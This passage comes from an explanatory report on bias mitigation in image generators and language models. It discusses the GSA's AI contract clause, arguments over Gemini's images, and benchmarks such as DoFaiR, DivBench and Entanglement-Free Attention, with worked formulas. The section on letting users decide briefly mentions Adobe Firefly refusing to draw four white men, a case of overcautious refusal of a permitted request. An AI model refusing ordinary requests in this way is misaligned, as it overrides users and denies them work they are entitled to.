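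The final clause is milder than either draft. GSA removed the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments and nearly all mentions of "unbiased AI principles", as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately, and they must make it acknowledge uncertainty. The government can still run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". Contractors have seven days to report a material change that materially increases biased output.

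The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a deviation from GSA's existing regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists chatbots, AI agents and document tools among the products the clause covers if they handle government data. A chat assistant that also draws pictures could therefore be covered, while a stand-alone image generator probably would not be.

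The Pentagon has kept closer to the original wording. On 20 October 2026 its head of acquisition policy told purchasing officials that they must comply with the order and the budget office's guidance. He or she also supplied contract templates that officials could adapt to the risk of each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The order was still in force that month, but vendors could face different contract language at different agencies.

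### The argument that Google had the right aim

Margaret Mitchell founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team until Google fired her. In a 2024 essay for Time, she argued that Gemini's pictures came from applying AI ethics badly, but that the aim of showing more than white people was sound. Google seemed to have foreseen that a generator might overrepresent white people in neutral or positive scenes, which Mitchell thought would amplify a white-dominant view of the world. She thought the developers had got this part largely right.

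Mitchell thought Gemini's developers had skipped an analysis of foreseeable use. Before release, a team should list who will use the system and for what, including misuse, and decide how it should respond in each context. Historical pictures clearly belong on that list. Gemini appeared to treat every request alike. Mitchell suggested that a better system would determine whether the user wanted a historical or a varied picture, and whether the request was ambiguous or malicious.

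Parts of this account are conjecture. Mitchell inferred that Gemini probably had a component for showing darker skin tones, and she guessed that staff with the right expertise had too little influence. She was also a former employee with a grievance, as the essay shows. But her main technical claim, that a system can vary the people it depicts in some contexts but not others, can be tested without access to Google.

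Some of Gemini's critics accepted part of this position. In 2024, the technology newsletter Stratechery called the pictures ridiculous because many concerned actual history, but it expressed some sympathy for companies' sensitivity to bias in imagined scenes. Raghavan made a similar distinction, writing that Google's users come from all over the world and that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want a range of people.

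None of this determines what mix of people a model should show for "a CEO". Saying that white people are overrepresented assumes some correct share, which Mitchell's essay does not specify. A developer who follows her advice will avoid depicting Black Wehrmacht soldiers, but will still have to choose whether images of CEOs should show groups in equal shares or match the actual workforce.

### The argument for letting users decide

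A third position leaves that choice to the user, who knows what the picture is for. A charity recruiting women into engineering may want a picture of only women, while a historian needs one of the people who were there. A novelist imagining a different Second World War might want a Black German officer, and a generator that changed the officer's race for historical accuracy would override the user just as Firefly did when it refused to draw four white men.

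The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" doesn't state the doctor's sex, but an English translation needs a pronoun, so Google Translate showed both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) recommend this kind of intervention for open-ended tasks because it makes the user choose explicitly.

The method is harder to apply to pictures. Two sexes and four categories of descent make eight combinations, too many for a set of four images, even without considering age or disability. Somebody must decide which combinations to offer and in what order. Many users will also take the first acceptable picture, so the default still determines much of what other people see, even though neither those viewers nor the people whose group is portrayed wrote the prompt.

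The three positions can still be combined by ranking the targets. An explicit request comes first, then any facts the prompt implies. A published default mix applies only when neither settles what the person should look like. Under this ranking, the 1943 soldier is a white man in nearly every picture unless the user asks otherwise. The Lagos family is nearly always Nigerian, but how the family lives varies between pictures. Real disagreement remains only over prompts such as "a CEO", where the developer should state the target so that others can dispute it.

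### Difference awareness

Combining targets requires a model that can detect when group identity matters. Wang and colleagues call the ability to treat groups differently "difference awareness" and the ability to do so only when appropriate "contextual awareness". Their examples of failure include the chat model Claude responding that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women, and Gemini recommending the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China.

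Most earlier tests couldn't detect such failures. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 of them treated any difference between groups as bias, so a model that ignored identity completely could get a perfect score.

They also separate three kinds of question. A descriptive question has a factual answer, such as which religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum from a particular country. A normative question depends on stated values, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. A correlation question leaves open whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. The prompt "a 1943 German soldier" is close to a descriptive question, while "a CEO" is a correlation question, which is why the same rewriting rule can look absurd for the soldier and reasonable for the CEO.

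Wang and colleagues built four descriptive and four normative benchmarks with 2,000 questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half the questions and treats them alike in the rest. One question asks which item a shop that forbids headwear could make a job applicant remove. US law generally requires the employer to accommodate a hijab but not a baseball cap, so a model that treats the two alike is wrong.

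Each question offers group 1, group 2 or no difference. The scores are:

Difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

Contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

On questions where the groups do differ, A counts the answers that pick the correct group, B the wrong group and C "no difference". On questions where the model should treat the groups alike, D and E count the answers that pick one group or the other. Random guessing scores one third on both measures.

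Suppose a model picks the correct group in 600 of the 1,000 questions where a difference exists, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the others. Its difference awareness is 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 0.75. A model that picked the correct group in every question where a difference exists, but also picked a group in every other question, would score 1.0 and 0.5. Reporting both scores shows when a developer has improved one by worsening the other.

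The researchers tested ten language models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Google's small Gemma-2 model scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness tests, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness, which suggests that greater general ability alone will not solve the problem.

The experiment most relevant to mitigation compared three of the larger models with and without four published debiasing prompts. One prompt stated that considering any protected characteristic was illegal. The prompts lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, especially on the normative questions. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might then say that neither sex was. The asylum questions were an exception, perhaps because the prompts made models more likely to grant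 a claim to one group than to deny both.

The same models answered the same questions with and without the prompts, which is strong evidence that the prompts caused the decline. Prompts that encouraged models to recognise differences had the opposite problem, raising difference awareness but lowering contextual awareness. A single standing instruction is therefore unlikely to be enough for either text or images.

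The benchmark uses multiple-choice questions, which may not predict what a model writes in a story, and half of its tests assume an American setting. The legal test has only 66 distinct scenarios, reworded about 15 times each. Anyone who rejects the values behind a normative test should also reject its score, so Wang and colleagues advise against averaging the eight results.

### How DoFaiR scores a historical picture

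While Wang and colleagues tested language models' answers, the DoFaiR benchmark tests the images that models generate. Wan and colleagues used it on DALL·E 3, which produced the racially mixed Founding Fathers. The benchmark has 756 entries, 600 on race and 156 on gender. Each names a historical event, a role in it, the group that dominated that role and all the groups involved.

Wan and colleagues built the entries largely by machine. GPT-4o generated events from different periods and cultures, with three roles for each. A search program retrieved Wikipedia passages about who took part, and GPT-4o used them to label the groups. Two people then checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

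To test a generator, the researchers ask it for faces of representative people in the role. Software called FairFace finds each face in the picture and assigns it to one of two genders and one of seven races: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern or Latino. The two most useful scores compare the groups in the picture with those in the entry:

Involved-group accuracy = (groups correctly present + groups correctly absent) / all possible groups

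Diversity divergence = (number of groups in the picture − number of groups in the record) / all possible groups

If only white people held a role, a picture of it with white, Black and East Asian faces correctly includes one group and correctly leaves out four, so its accuracy is 5/7, or 71%. It shows three groups instead of one, so its divergence is (3 − 1)/7 = 2/7, or 29%. Wan and colleagues average each score over all the pictures. A divergence near zero is best, and a negative one means the pictures show too few groups.

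Both formulas consider only which groups appear, not how many people belong to each. A picture with one Black man among twenty white men gets the same scores as one divided evenly between Black and white men. The formulas can also miss the complete replacement of one group by another. If every person in the example above were Black, the picture would wrongly omit one group and wrongly include another, so its accuracy would again be 5/7, but its divergence would be zero, the ideal score. DoFaiR therefore also measures whether the most common group is the right one, and an evaluator should not report divergence alone.

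### What diversity prompts and retrieved facts did to accuracy

Wan and colleagues tested DALL·E 3 without a diversity instruction and with each of two instructions from earlier research. One asked for people "from diverse racial groups". The other added a clause saying anyone can hold the role, whatever their skin colour or race. They also tried three ways of protecting accuracy while keeping the diversity instruction. The table gives the results for race.

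| DALL·E 3, race entries | Accuracy, "diverse groups" prompt | Accuracy, "anyone can" prompt | Divergence, "diverse groups" prompt | Divergence, "anyone can" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity prompt (baseline) | 64.9% | 64.9% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Diversity prompt only | 56.6% | 56.4% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| With "think step by step" | 64.8% | 62.9% | 21.1% | 23.5% |
| With facts recalled by a language model | 66.1% | 60.9% | 22.0% | 26.3% |
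| With facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 69.5% | 15.0% | 14.4% |

Multiplying these figures by seven gives the number of groups per picture. At baseline, DALL·E 3 got 4.5 of the seven groups right in an average picture and showed about 1.3 groups too many. With a diversity prompt, it got four right and showed about two too many. Tossing a coin for each group would get 3.5 right on average, so the baseline was already poor.

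The retrieval method, which Wan and colleagues call fact-augmented intervention, has four steps:

1. Software writes search queries about who took part in the event.
2. It retrieves matching passages from Wikipedia.
3. A language model reads the passages and works out which groups were involved.
4. The language model adds this information to the prompt, and DALL·E 3 draws the picture.

Accuracy was higher with retrieved facts than at baseline, even though the prompt still included the diversity instruction. Plain step-by-step reasoning helped less. In some cases the language model correctly inferred that only men had taken part, but nothing in the instructions gave this fact priority, and the model then generated a plan to change it to satisfy the diversity instruction.

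The fix might work less well elsewhere than on this benchmark, because GPT-4o and Wikipedia supplied both the answer key and the facts in the prompt. The software also built its search queries the same way for both. If Wikipedia or GPT-4o was wrong about an event, the picture and the answer key could share the error, and the benchmark would count the picture as correct. The human check reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Every DoFaiR entry also has a historical answer, so the results can't show whether the method would keep a varied set of people for a prompt like "a CEO".

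### How far to trust the DoFaiR figures

The comparison between prompts used the same model and historical entries, so the diversity instruction very probably caused the fall of about eight percentage points in racial accuracy. Stable Diffusion 2.0's accuracy also fell, from 63.7% to 60.8% with one prompt and 58.6% with the other.

However, the prompts included explicit requests for diversity, so a generator that responds to "from diverse racial groups" by drawing several races is following instructions. The experiment imitates a hidden rule that adds such words to a user's request, but it doesn't test the rules that OpenAI or Google used. A real product may add its terms only to some prompts or word them more carefully.

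The DALL·E 3 baseline is also uncertain because OpenAI's system may already have rewritten the prompts before generating images. If so, the experiment compared some diversity injection with more of it, and the full effect could be larger than eight points. Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open model that the researchers ran themselves, had a similar baseline of 63.7%. A model can therefore be this inaccurate without hidden rewriting, so DALL·E 3's baseline is not evidence that its prompts were rewritten.

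FairFace classifies race by how a generated face looks, which adds another source of error. A single mislabeled face can make an accurate picture appear to include a group it doesn't. If a picture shows ten white men and the software mislabels one face in ten on average, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. These errors affect every condition, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the absolute scores.

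The gender results have a more basic problem. For the "diverse groups" prompt, the published table gives DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion the same four scores to two decimal places. Two different models are very unlikely to produce identical scores, and the most likely explanation is that someone copied one row over the other.

This probable error affects the study's headline number. Wan and colleagues report that diversity prompts increased divergence by 181.66% on average, which is exactly the mean of the four increases for DALL·E 3, two for race and two for gender. The race increases were 50% and 63%. Both gender increases exceeded 300%, partly because the gender baseline was so low, and one of them comes from the duplicated row. The race increases alone average about 57%, which is a safer estimate of the prompts' effect.

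### Newer tests of historical accuracy

DoFaiR penalises diversity that contradicts history, but it can't reward diversity when a prompt leaves the person's race and gender open. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivBench, a benchmark that tests both cases. Of its 60 prompts, 20 leave race and gender open, such as "CEO" and "farmer", 20 imply a gender, such as "pope" or "nun", and 20 imply a race, such as "samurai". The researchers checked the implied identities against sources such as Wikidata, a public database that, for example, lists every king of France as male.

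DivBench uses two standard measures. Precision is the share of groups shown that belong in the picture, and recall is the share of groups that belong and appear. A blanket diversity rule tends to produce low precision and high recall. For example, a generator that draws both male and female popes has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1 for gender. An uncorrected model tends to produce high precision and low recall, as when it draws only male CEOs, which gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2.

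Friedrich and colleagues generated 100 images per prompt with nine models. Nearly all had high precision, and most had low recall. DALL·E 3 had both, which suggests that in 2025 it seldom added variety where it didn't belong. Adobe Firefly had the highest recall but lower precision than the others, which is consistent with the images of Black German soldiers that Albergotti had found the year before.

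The researchers then tried different ways of adding diversity to Stable Diffusion 3.5. When they steered the model towards random genders and races regardless of the prompt, variety increased but precision fell. In another version, they ran the language model Llama 3 several times on each prompt and took a majority vote on which identities fitted. The system then wrote suitable identities into the prompt. This context-aware rewriting had the best precision and recall of all the methods tested, including Firefly's.

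These results support Mitchell's claim that a system can distinguish between the two kinds of request. They also show that the problem with prompt rewriting was how companies applied it, since the best method here was a form of rewriting. The evidence is still thin, at 60 prompts, and some labels are doubtful. For example, DivBench lists "Olympic medal winner" among the prompts with an assigned race, although medallists come from all four of its racial categories.

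Firefly also had the highest combined score of the nine models, because the formula gives precision and recall equal weight. A publisher of history textbooks would probably weight them differently from an advertising agency. Reporting the two scores separately lets each reader decide how much an inaccurate image of a pope matters compared with a set of CEO images that leaves out women.

A larger study, *Synthetic History* (2025), looked beyond race and gender. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić generated 30,000 images with three open models, using prompts such as "a person listening to music in the 18th century". A language model proposed objects that would be out of place, and three models that can interpret images, including GPT-4o, voted on whether each one appeared. The objects detected included headphones in images of the eighteenth century, a laptop in the 1930s and a smartphone in the 1950s.

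No company's product added a hidden diversity rule to these prompts, so historical errors are common even without bias mitigation. An inaccurate picture is therefore weak evidence that a mitigation caused the error.

The study's demographic results need more caution. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić compared the people in the images with a language model's estimate of the plausible demographic mix for each activity and period. But their prompts name no country, and a person farming in the seventeenth century could be in China, Peru or France. The estimated racial mix depends on which places the language model assumed, so a mismatch could reflect those assumptions as much as the image model's errors.

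Stable Diffusion XL, one of the models, drew most scenes from earlier centuries as engravings, so the researchers changed the prompts to ask for photorealism and discourage black and white. The share of engravings among seventeenth-century scenes fell only from 93% to 83%. Among twentieth-century scenes, illustrations were already the most common style, and their share rose from 35% to 82%. The style classifier may have mistaken some glossy, photograph-like images for illustrations. Even so, the new prompts, which were meant to reduce the model's visual stereotypes, made its twentieth-century pictures look more alike.

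## Testing what else changes when an identity is added

A mitigation can produce the intended mix of people and still change what surrounds them. To check for this, a tester compares the same picture with and without the change of identity. This is possible because an image generator starts from random noise set by a number called the seed. An open model given the same prompt, settings and seed will draw the same picture again. If a developer then switches on a mitigation and changes nothing else, any difference in the picture comes from the mitigation.

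### The paired test

1. Generate pictures from a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor in a hospital", and record each seed.
2. Generate them again from the same prompt and seeds with the mitigation on.
3. Use segmentation software to mark the pixels that belong to a person.
4. Compare everything outside the marked area, then separately compare what the person wears and holds.

Software can measure how much the background changed, but not what the change means. A house that moves slightly to the left may differ in more pixels than one whose paint has started to peel. A person therefore has to label each background, for instance as wealthy or run-down, without knowing which images were generated with the mitigation.

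The tester should then sort the labels by group. If the house becomes shabbier in 30 of 100 pairs and smarter in 30 for every race, the mitigation is changing the background but not associating any group with poverty. If it becomes shabbier in 30 pairs where the man becomes Indian, but in only five where he becomes white, the mitigation has created a stereotype.

When the mitigation adds a word to the prompt, the test also needs a control word unrelated to identity, because almost any new word alters the composition. A tester who adds "Indian" could also run the prompt with "tall" instead. If both words change the layout of the house but only "Indian" makes it look poorer, the poorer look comes from the identity.

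Some commercial image services don't let users fix the seed. Testers must then compare whole sets of pictures, and they need more pictures because chance differences between individual ones no longer cancel out.

### The successful man and his house

*Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares images generated from the same seeds with and without bias mitigation, using the prompt "face of successful man with his house". Without mitigation, Stable Diffusion generated images of men from a narrow range of racial backgrounds. The two published mitigations tested were Unified Concept Editing, which changes the model's attention weights, and Interpret Diffusion, which adds a learned direction to the network's internal features.

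Both mitigations produced more Black and Indian men, but they also changed the material and architecture of the houses. Some groups now appeared with poor or deteriorating homes. Counting the men by race would have shown the improvement but missed the changes to the houses.

Because the pictures share seeds, the mitigations almost certainly caused the changes in them. But Park and colleagues show examples and do not count how often each group's house became poorer, so it is unknown how common this is. Their larger measurements show that backgrounds changed substantially, but not that one group's backgrounds changed in the same direction.

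### Why identity affects the background

Stable Diffusion works on a grid of positions, and each position takes in information from the prompt through a mechanism called cross-attention. The position supplies a query, and each word supplies a key and a value. The better the query matches a word's key, the more of that word's value the position receives:

Cross-attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. The softmax function turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

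This formula doesn't confine "Indian" to the man's face, so a position on the wall of the house can also give weight to the word. The text encoder also processes the whole prompt together, so its representation of "house" may already reflect "Indian".

The effect of adding an identity word depends on the training images. Suppose captions mention that a man is Indian mostly when he is photographed in a village, while a man outside an American suburban house is captioned "a man". The word "Indian" then predicts the setting as well as the face, and the captions give the model no basis for separating the two. This explanation is plausible, but Park and colleagues did not trace the poorer houses to particular training images. They attribute Interpret Diffusion's large background changes to its method, which applies the same direction everywhere in the picture.

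### How Entanglement-Free Attention limits the change

The researchers' own method, Entanglement-Free Attention, adds an identity to the attention calculation and trains the model to apply that identity only to people.

1. Stable Diffusion generates 2,000 pictures for each identity, from prompts such as "a female person". Segmentation software marks the person in each.
2. For each identity, a small network learns to predict how much attention each grid position should give it. The new scores join those for the user's words: softmax([QKᵀ / √d, AP]) [V, Vₐ]. AP is the small network's output, and Vₐ contains the values for the added identity.
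3. In one training exercise, the picture and prompt both already show a woman. A penalty on any attention to "female" teaches the network to leave such pictures alone.
4. In another, the picture shows a woman but the prompt asks for a man. The network must help the model reconstruct the woman, and only errors inside the person mask count. A penalty discourages attention to "female" everywhere else.
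5. When a user requests a picture, the system draws an identity with equal odds and applies the matching network. It no longer needs a mask.

Suppose two words in the prompt each score 1 at some position. An added identity that scores 3 there receives 79% of the attention (e³ / (2e + e³)), while one that scores −5 receives about 0.1%. The network can therefore change a face strongly while barely affecting the wall behind it, if the identity scores high on the face and low on the wall.

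### Results and limits of the method

Park and colleagues generated 160 pictures for each of 36 occupations. The table shows their results for race when the prompt also named a setting. Imbalance is 0 when all racial groups have equal shares and 1 when everyone belongs to one group. PSNR, in decibels, measures how closely the area outside the person matches the original picture. The last column compares the whole pictures, including details such as a doctor's stethoscope.

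| Method | Racial imbalance | Background match (PSNR) | Whole-picture similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.55 | – | – |
| Concept Algebra | 0.58 | 16.6 | 0.84 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.41 | 17.8 | 0.80 |
| Finetuning Diffusion | 0.37 | 16.5 | 0.77 |
| Interpret Diffusion | 0.23 | 13.7 | 0.58 |
| Entanglement-Free Attention | 0.06 | 28.6 | 0.96 |

Interpret Diffusion balanced race best among the earlier methods but altered the pictures most. Its PSNR corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 52 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, compared with about 10 for the new method. The researchers also tested the methods on nearly 15,000 captions of photographs without people, where a mitigation aimed at people should have no effect. Their method again changed the pictures least.

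The person mask accounts for only part of the advantage. In a test on gender with simpler prompts, training without the mask lowered PSNR from 32.5 to 29.3, still far above the 22.6 of the best earlier method. Park and colleagues suspect that, even without the mask, attention tends to fall on the parts of a picture relevant to the identity.

The method has a fixed list of identities: two genders and four races (white, Black, Asian and Indian), with young and old added in one experiment. It has no network for a Latino man or a wheelchair user, so it can't deliberately include either. The researchers acknowledge that assuming a fixed type of bias may limit the method's use.

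The method also treats every change outside the person as an error. This prevents an Indian man from getting a poorer house, but it gives him the house the model drew for its default successful man. Keeping the default setting is probably right for a doctor in a hospital, but for a family at home in Lagos it could remove differences that should be there. The equal-odds draw would still put people of the wrong race among the delegates of 1787, because the method controls where a change appears, not whether it is appropriate.

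The balance scores are less certain than the background scores because they come from CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also uses CLIP's text encoder to read prompts. A face that CLIP classifies as Indian might not look Indian to a person.

The experiments also used only Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model. Newer models such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 process words and image positions together, so each can influence the other. *FAIRFLOW* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods built around cross-attention do not transfer directly to this design.

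Chen and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 3 from the same seed on prompts that gave an occupation alone, the occupation with a stereotypical identity, and the occupation with the opposite identity. Early in generation, the model's internal representation of the plain occupation moved towards the stereotypical version, apparently because the half-finished picture was influencing how the model represented the words. They also warn that a correction learned from prompts differing only in identity tends to change the background and lighting too, unless training limits the correction's size. Identity therefore remains entangled with other parts of the image in this newer design.

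### Objects made "for" a group

Adding an identity word to a prompt can change how an object looks even when nobody is in the picture. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, compared prompts such as "car, one product only, no people" with versions that specified a car "for women" or "for elderly people". They tested five image models on eight everyday objects. Each model generated 20 images of each object with no group named and 20 for each of nine groups defined by age, gender or ethnicity, for a total of 8,000 images.

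GPT-4o identified features that varied between pictures, such as a car's body type, and then labelled every picture. One of the researchers, who had not worked on the labelling, checked 1,040 labels and agreed with 92.3% of them. The study compares sets of pictures rather than pairs with matching seeds, so it can show that a group's cars differ on average but not how a particular car would have changed.

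OpenAI's GPT Image-1 drew only sedans when the prompt named no group. It drew only hatchbacks for young adults, and 19 of the 20 cars it drew for Black people were SUVs. All 20 laptops that Flux 2 Pro drew for women were rose gold. Google's Nano Banana 2, tested later, also drew only rose gold laptops for women.

Choi and colleagues' headline figure is that all 20 pictures shared a feature in 852 cases, which they describe as 26.6% of combinations of model, object and group. But there are only 360 such combinations. The percentage fits a total of 3,200, reached by counting eight features separately and including the prompts that named no group. Some of this uniformity, such as GPT Image-1's default sedans, therefore has nothing to do with identity. A better measure is how often naming a group changed the pictures. The difference was statistically significant at the 1% level in 269 of the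 360 combinations.

Some differences may also reflect what the prompt asked for. Imagen 4 and Flux drew menstrual cups for "cup for women". Choi and colleagues call this the most extreme bias they observed, but the phrase is ambiguous and a menstrual cup could be a reasonable reading of it. Large keys on a laptop for elderly people might help some buyers, though they become a stereotype if every such laptop has them.

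The audit used prompts that request products. The results suggest that a mitigation that rewrites "a person with a laptop" as "a woman with a laptop" could also change the laptop, but the audit did not test this.

It did test two mitigations, on three models, cars and sofas, and three pairs of groups. Adding "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompt reduced the differences between groups by 30.9% on average. The results for variety within each group depended on the model:

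| Model | Difference between groups | Uniformity within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Flux 2 Pro | −34.7% | −5.5% |
| GPT Image-1 | −32.8% | +9.9% |
| Qwen-Image | −24.6% | +19.3% |

Flux improved on both measures. GPT Image-1's cars for men and women became more alike, but they converged on one narrow design. "Loss of variety" describes this more accurately than Choi and colleagues' account of one stereotype replacing another, because a model that gives men and women the same car is no longer assigning a trait by group. Qwen-Image's result is more worrying, because its cars for men and women remained largely distinct while the cars within each group became more uniform. The overall change in uniformity was not statistically significant, so the evidence for a general pattern is weak.

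### When one correction changes another bias

BiasConnect, the tool Shukla and colleagues used to study interactions between biases, estimates a mitigation's side effects before a developer applies it. For an occupation such as "athlete", it generates 48 pictures from the plain prompt and 48 for each identity in a category such as ethnicity. A second model answers multiple-choice questions about each picture, covering gender, age, clothing and other features. To simulate a mitigation that balances ethnicity, BiasConnect then combines equal numbers of pictures from each ethnicity and checks whether the other features moved closer to an even split.

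Balancing ethnicity in images of athletes made gender less balanced, with a score of −0.40 on a scale from −1 to 1, mainly because most of the South Asian athletes were men. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's images of librarians, varying the clothing also varied the expressions (+0.31). Informally dressed librarians looked happy and formally dressed ones looked serious.

The librarian result counts as an improvement, but it reveals a serious weakness in the score. Clothing and mood can each be evenly split even when one almost completely determines the other. In the example of the successful man's house, suppose a model first draws only white men with expensive houses. A mitigation then makes half the men Black and gives every Black man a poor house. Race and housing are now both evenly split, so the effect on housing gets the best possible score, +1, even though the mitigation has created the stereotype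 a tester should look for.

A table of housing by race would reveal the problem. *BiasConnect* (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, counted each feature separately for each identity and used a chi-squared test to check whether feature and identity were related. The test can detect that housing depends on race, but a person still has to decide whether the link is harmful.

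Estimates from the later version correlated at 0.65 with the changes that followed a real mitigation. They can help a developer decide what to check, but they can't replace testing the mitigation itself. They also depend on the model that answers the questions. When Shukla and colleagues deliberately changed 5% of its answers, the scores moved by 10%.

*Embedding Arithmetic* (Sambandham and Schön, 2026) tests spillover more directly in newer models. Sambandham and Schön subtracted the embedding of a plain prompt from that of the same prompt with an identity added, and averaged the result over ten occupations. Adding the resulting direction to another prompt's embedding steers the image towards that identity. Many of the directions for different identities were correlated, whereas they would be at right angles if the model represented identities independently.

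They then steered gender alone for four other occupations in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, with 100 pictures in each condition. Gender became more balanced in all eight cases. Racial variety fell in four, rose in three and stayed the same in one. For firefighters in FLUX.1, the racial variety score fell from 0.17 to 0.08. If only two races appeared, the drop would be from about six people outside the majority to about two, which could easily be chance. Steering race and gender together raised the score to 0.82. Steering gender alone therefore did not reliably reduce racial variety, but did little to increase it.

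### Spillover in language models

Language models have no background to compare, so testers look for changes in how a model treats other groups. In the spillover study by Chand and colleagues, the models had between one and seven billion parameters, and every combination of model, technique and target made 160 experiments. The four techniques work in different ways:

- Logit steering calculates a "bias direction" from pairs such as "he is" and "she is", then subtracts it from the model's internal activity at one layer.
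- Activation patching does the same at the last five layers.
- Prompt debiasing adds an instruction to avoid a particular stereotype.
- BiasEdit changes some of the model's weights so that stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences become equally likely.

The test, StereoSet, gives a model a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and compares the probabilities the model assigns to three continuations. In one, he doesn't speak English. In another, he went to college and teaches. The third is an irrelevant remark about dogs.

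The average combined ICAT score often fell even for the type of bias an intervention targeted. Interventions against profession bias lowered the profession score by an average of 3.16 points. Those against racial bias lowered the race score by an average of 1.70 points and the profession score by 3.20.

ICAT combines language quality with balance, so a model's score can fall by about the same amount whether its stereotyping rises or falls. Suppose a model chooses a meaningful continuation in 90% of items and the stereotyped one in 60%. Its score is 90 × 40 / 50 = 72. If stereotyping rises to 62%, the score falls to 68.4. If stereotyping instead falls to 57% but meaningful choices drop to 80%, the score falls to 68.8.

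ICAT scores also don't show whether a bias has reversed. A model that prefers the stereotype in 60% of items gets the same score as one that prefers its opposite in 60%, if their language quality is equal. Testers therefore need to report language quality and stereotype preference separately for every dimension.

The separate results show that seven of the ten models lost language quality on average. One of the three largest reductions in stereotyping on an untargeted dimension came with a drop of more than 20% in language quality, so it was hardly a benefit. In other experiments, stereotyping fell on the targeted dimension and rose elsewhere, which is real spillover. Chand and colleagues describe this as frequent but do not say in how many experiments it occurred.

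BiasEdit reduced stereotype preference on its target in 72.5% of experiments. The other techniques did so in 35% to 45%, no better than an intervention with no effect might do. BiasEdit was trained on StereoSet examples, so its success may partly reflect training on the same kind of test.

Chand and colleagues attribute the spillover to entanglement, arguing that models learn race, religion, gender and profession as overlapping concepts. The before-and-after comparisons show that the interventions changed the scores, but not that this overlap was the reason. Removing any direction from a model's internal activity might damage the model. Here too, researchers could use a placebo, subtracting a random direction of similar strength to see whether religion scores fall as much as they do when the direction represents race. Chand and colleagues report no such comparison.

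## More women in generated stories, the same ranking of jobs

A language model can write about more women in every occupation and still portray the same occupations as women's work. Suppose post-training raises the share of women from 5% to 15% in stories about carpenters and from 90% to 97% in stories about nurses. The carpenters are still mostly men and the nurses almost all women. To detect this, a tester has to compare how the jobs rank by share of women, as well as the number of women.

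### Ten models and 106 occupations

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten language models for the opening of a story about a worker, including the main character's full name. The models included GPT-4o, several versions of Google's Gemini and the small open model Llama 3.2. Each model wrote 75 stories for each of 106 occupations, in separate conversations so that one story could not influence the next. Software inferred the character's gender from the name and was 98.8% accurate on 3,000 hand-labelled stories.

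Women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, and men did so in only five. In every model, the median occupation had fewer than 20% men, compared with 47% in US labour statistics. Even jobs that people see as neutral or slightly male, such as lawyer, often had mostly female characters.

The researchers then ranked the jobs by the share of men in each model's stories and compared this ranking with two others, one from the labour statistics and one from a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each occupation seemed.

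### What Kendall's tau measures

The comparison used Kendall's tau, which checks two rankings against each other one pair of items at a time. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same item first, and discordant if they disagree. For n items without ties:

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1) / 2]

C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, and the denominator is the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 if one ranking reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

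Suppose people rank four jobs from most female to most male as nurse, teacher, lawyer and carpenter. In a model's stories, women are 99% of nurses, 90% of teachers, 95% of lawyers and 40% of carpenters. Of the six possible pairs, only teacher and lawyer are in the wrong order, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. It would also be 0.67 if the model's shares were 60%, 40%, 50% and 5%, because the formula uses only the order. Tau can therefore detect a stereotyped ranking even when the number of women has risen overall, but it can't show whether the gaps between jobs have narrowed.

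The table gives the results for five of the ten models.

| Model | Tau with labour statistics | Tau with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.34 | 0.46 |

All ten models' rankings were closer to the human ratings than to the labour statistics. Ignoring ties, Gemma's tau of 0.74 means that the model and the raters put about 87% of pairs of jobs in the same order. Gemini 1.5 Pro's tau of 0.46 means about 73%, so its stories follow the stereotyped order much less closely.

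The difference between the two benchmarks is less certain. It ranges from 0.03 to 0.12, and Chen and colleagues don't report whether it is larger than chance would produce. The labour statistics also combine some jobs that the raters judged separately, such as "writer" and "author", and this alone may make them match the models' rankings less well. It is clearer that the models' rankings resemble both benchmarks, even though the stories contain far more women than either would predict.

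### The same order after post-training

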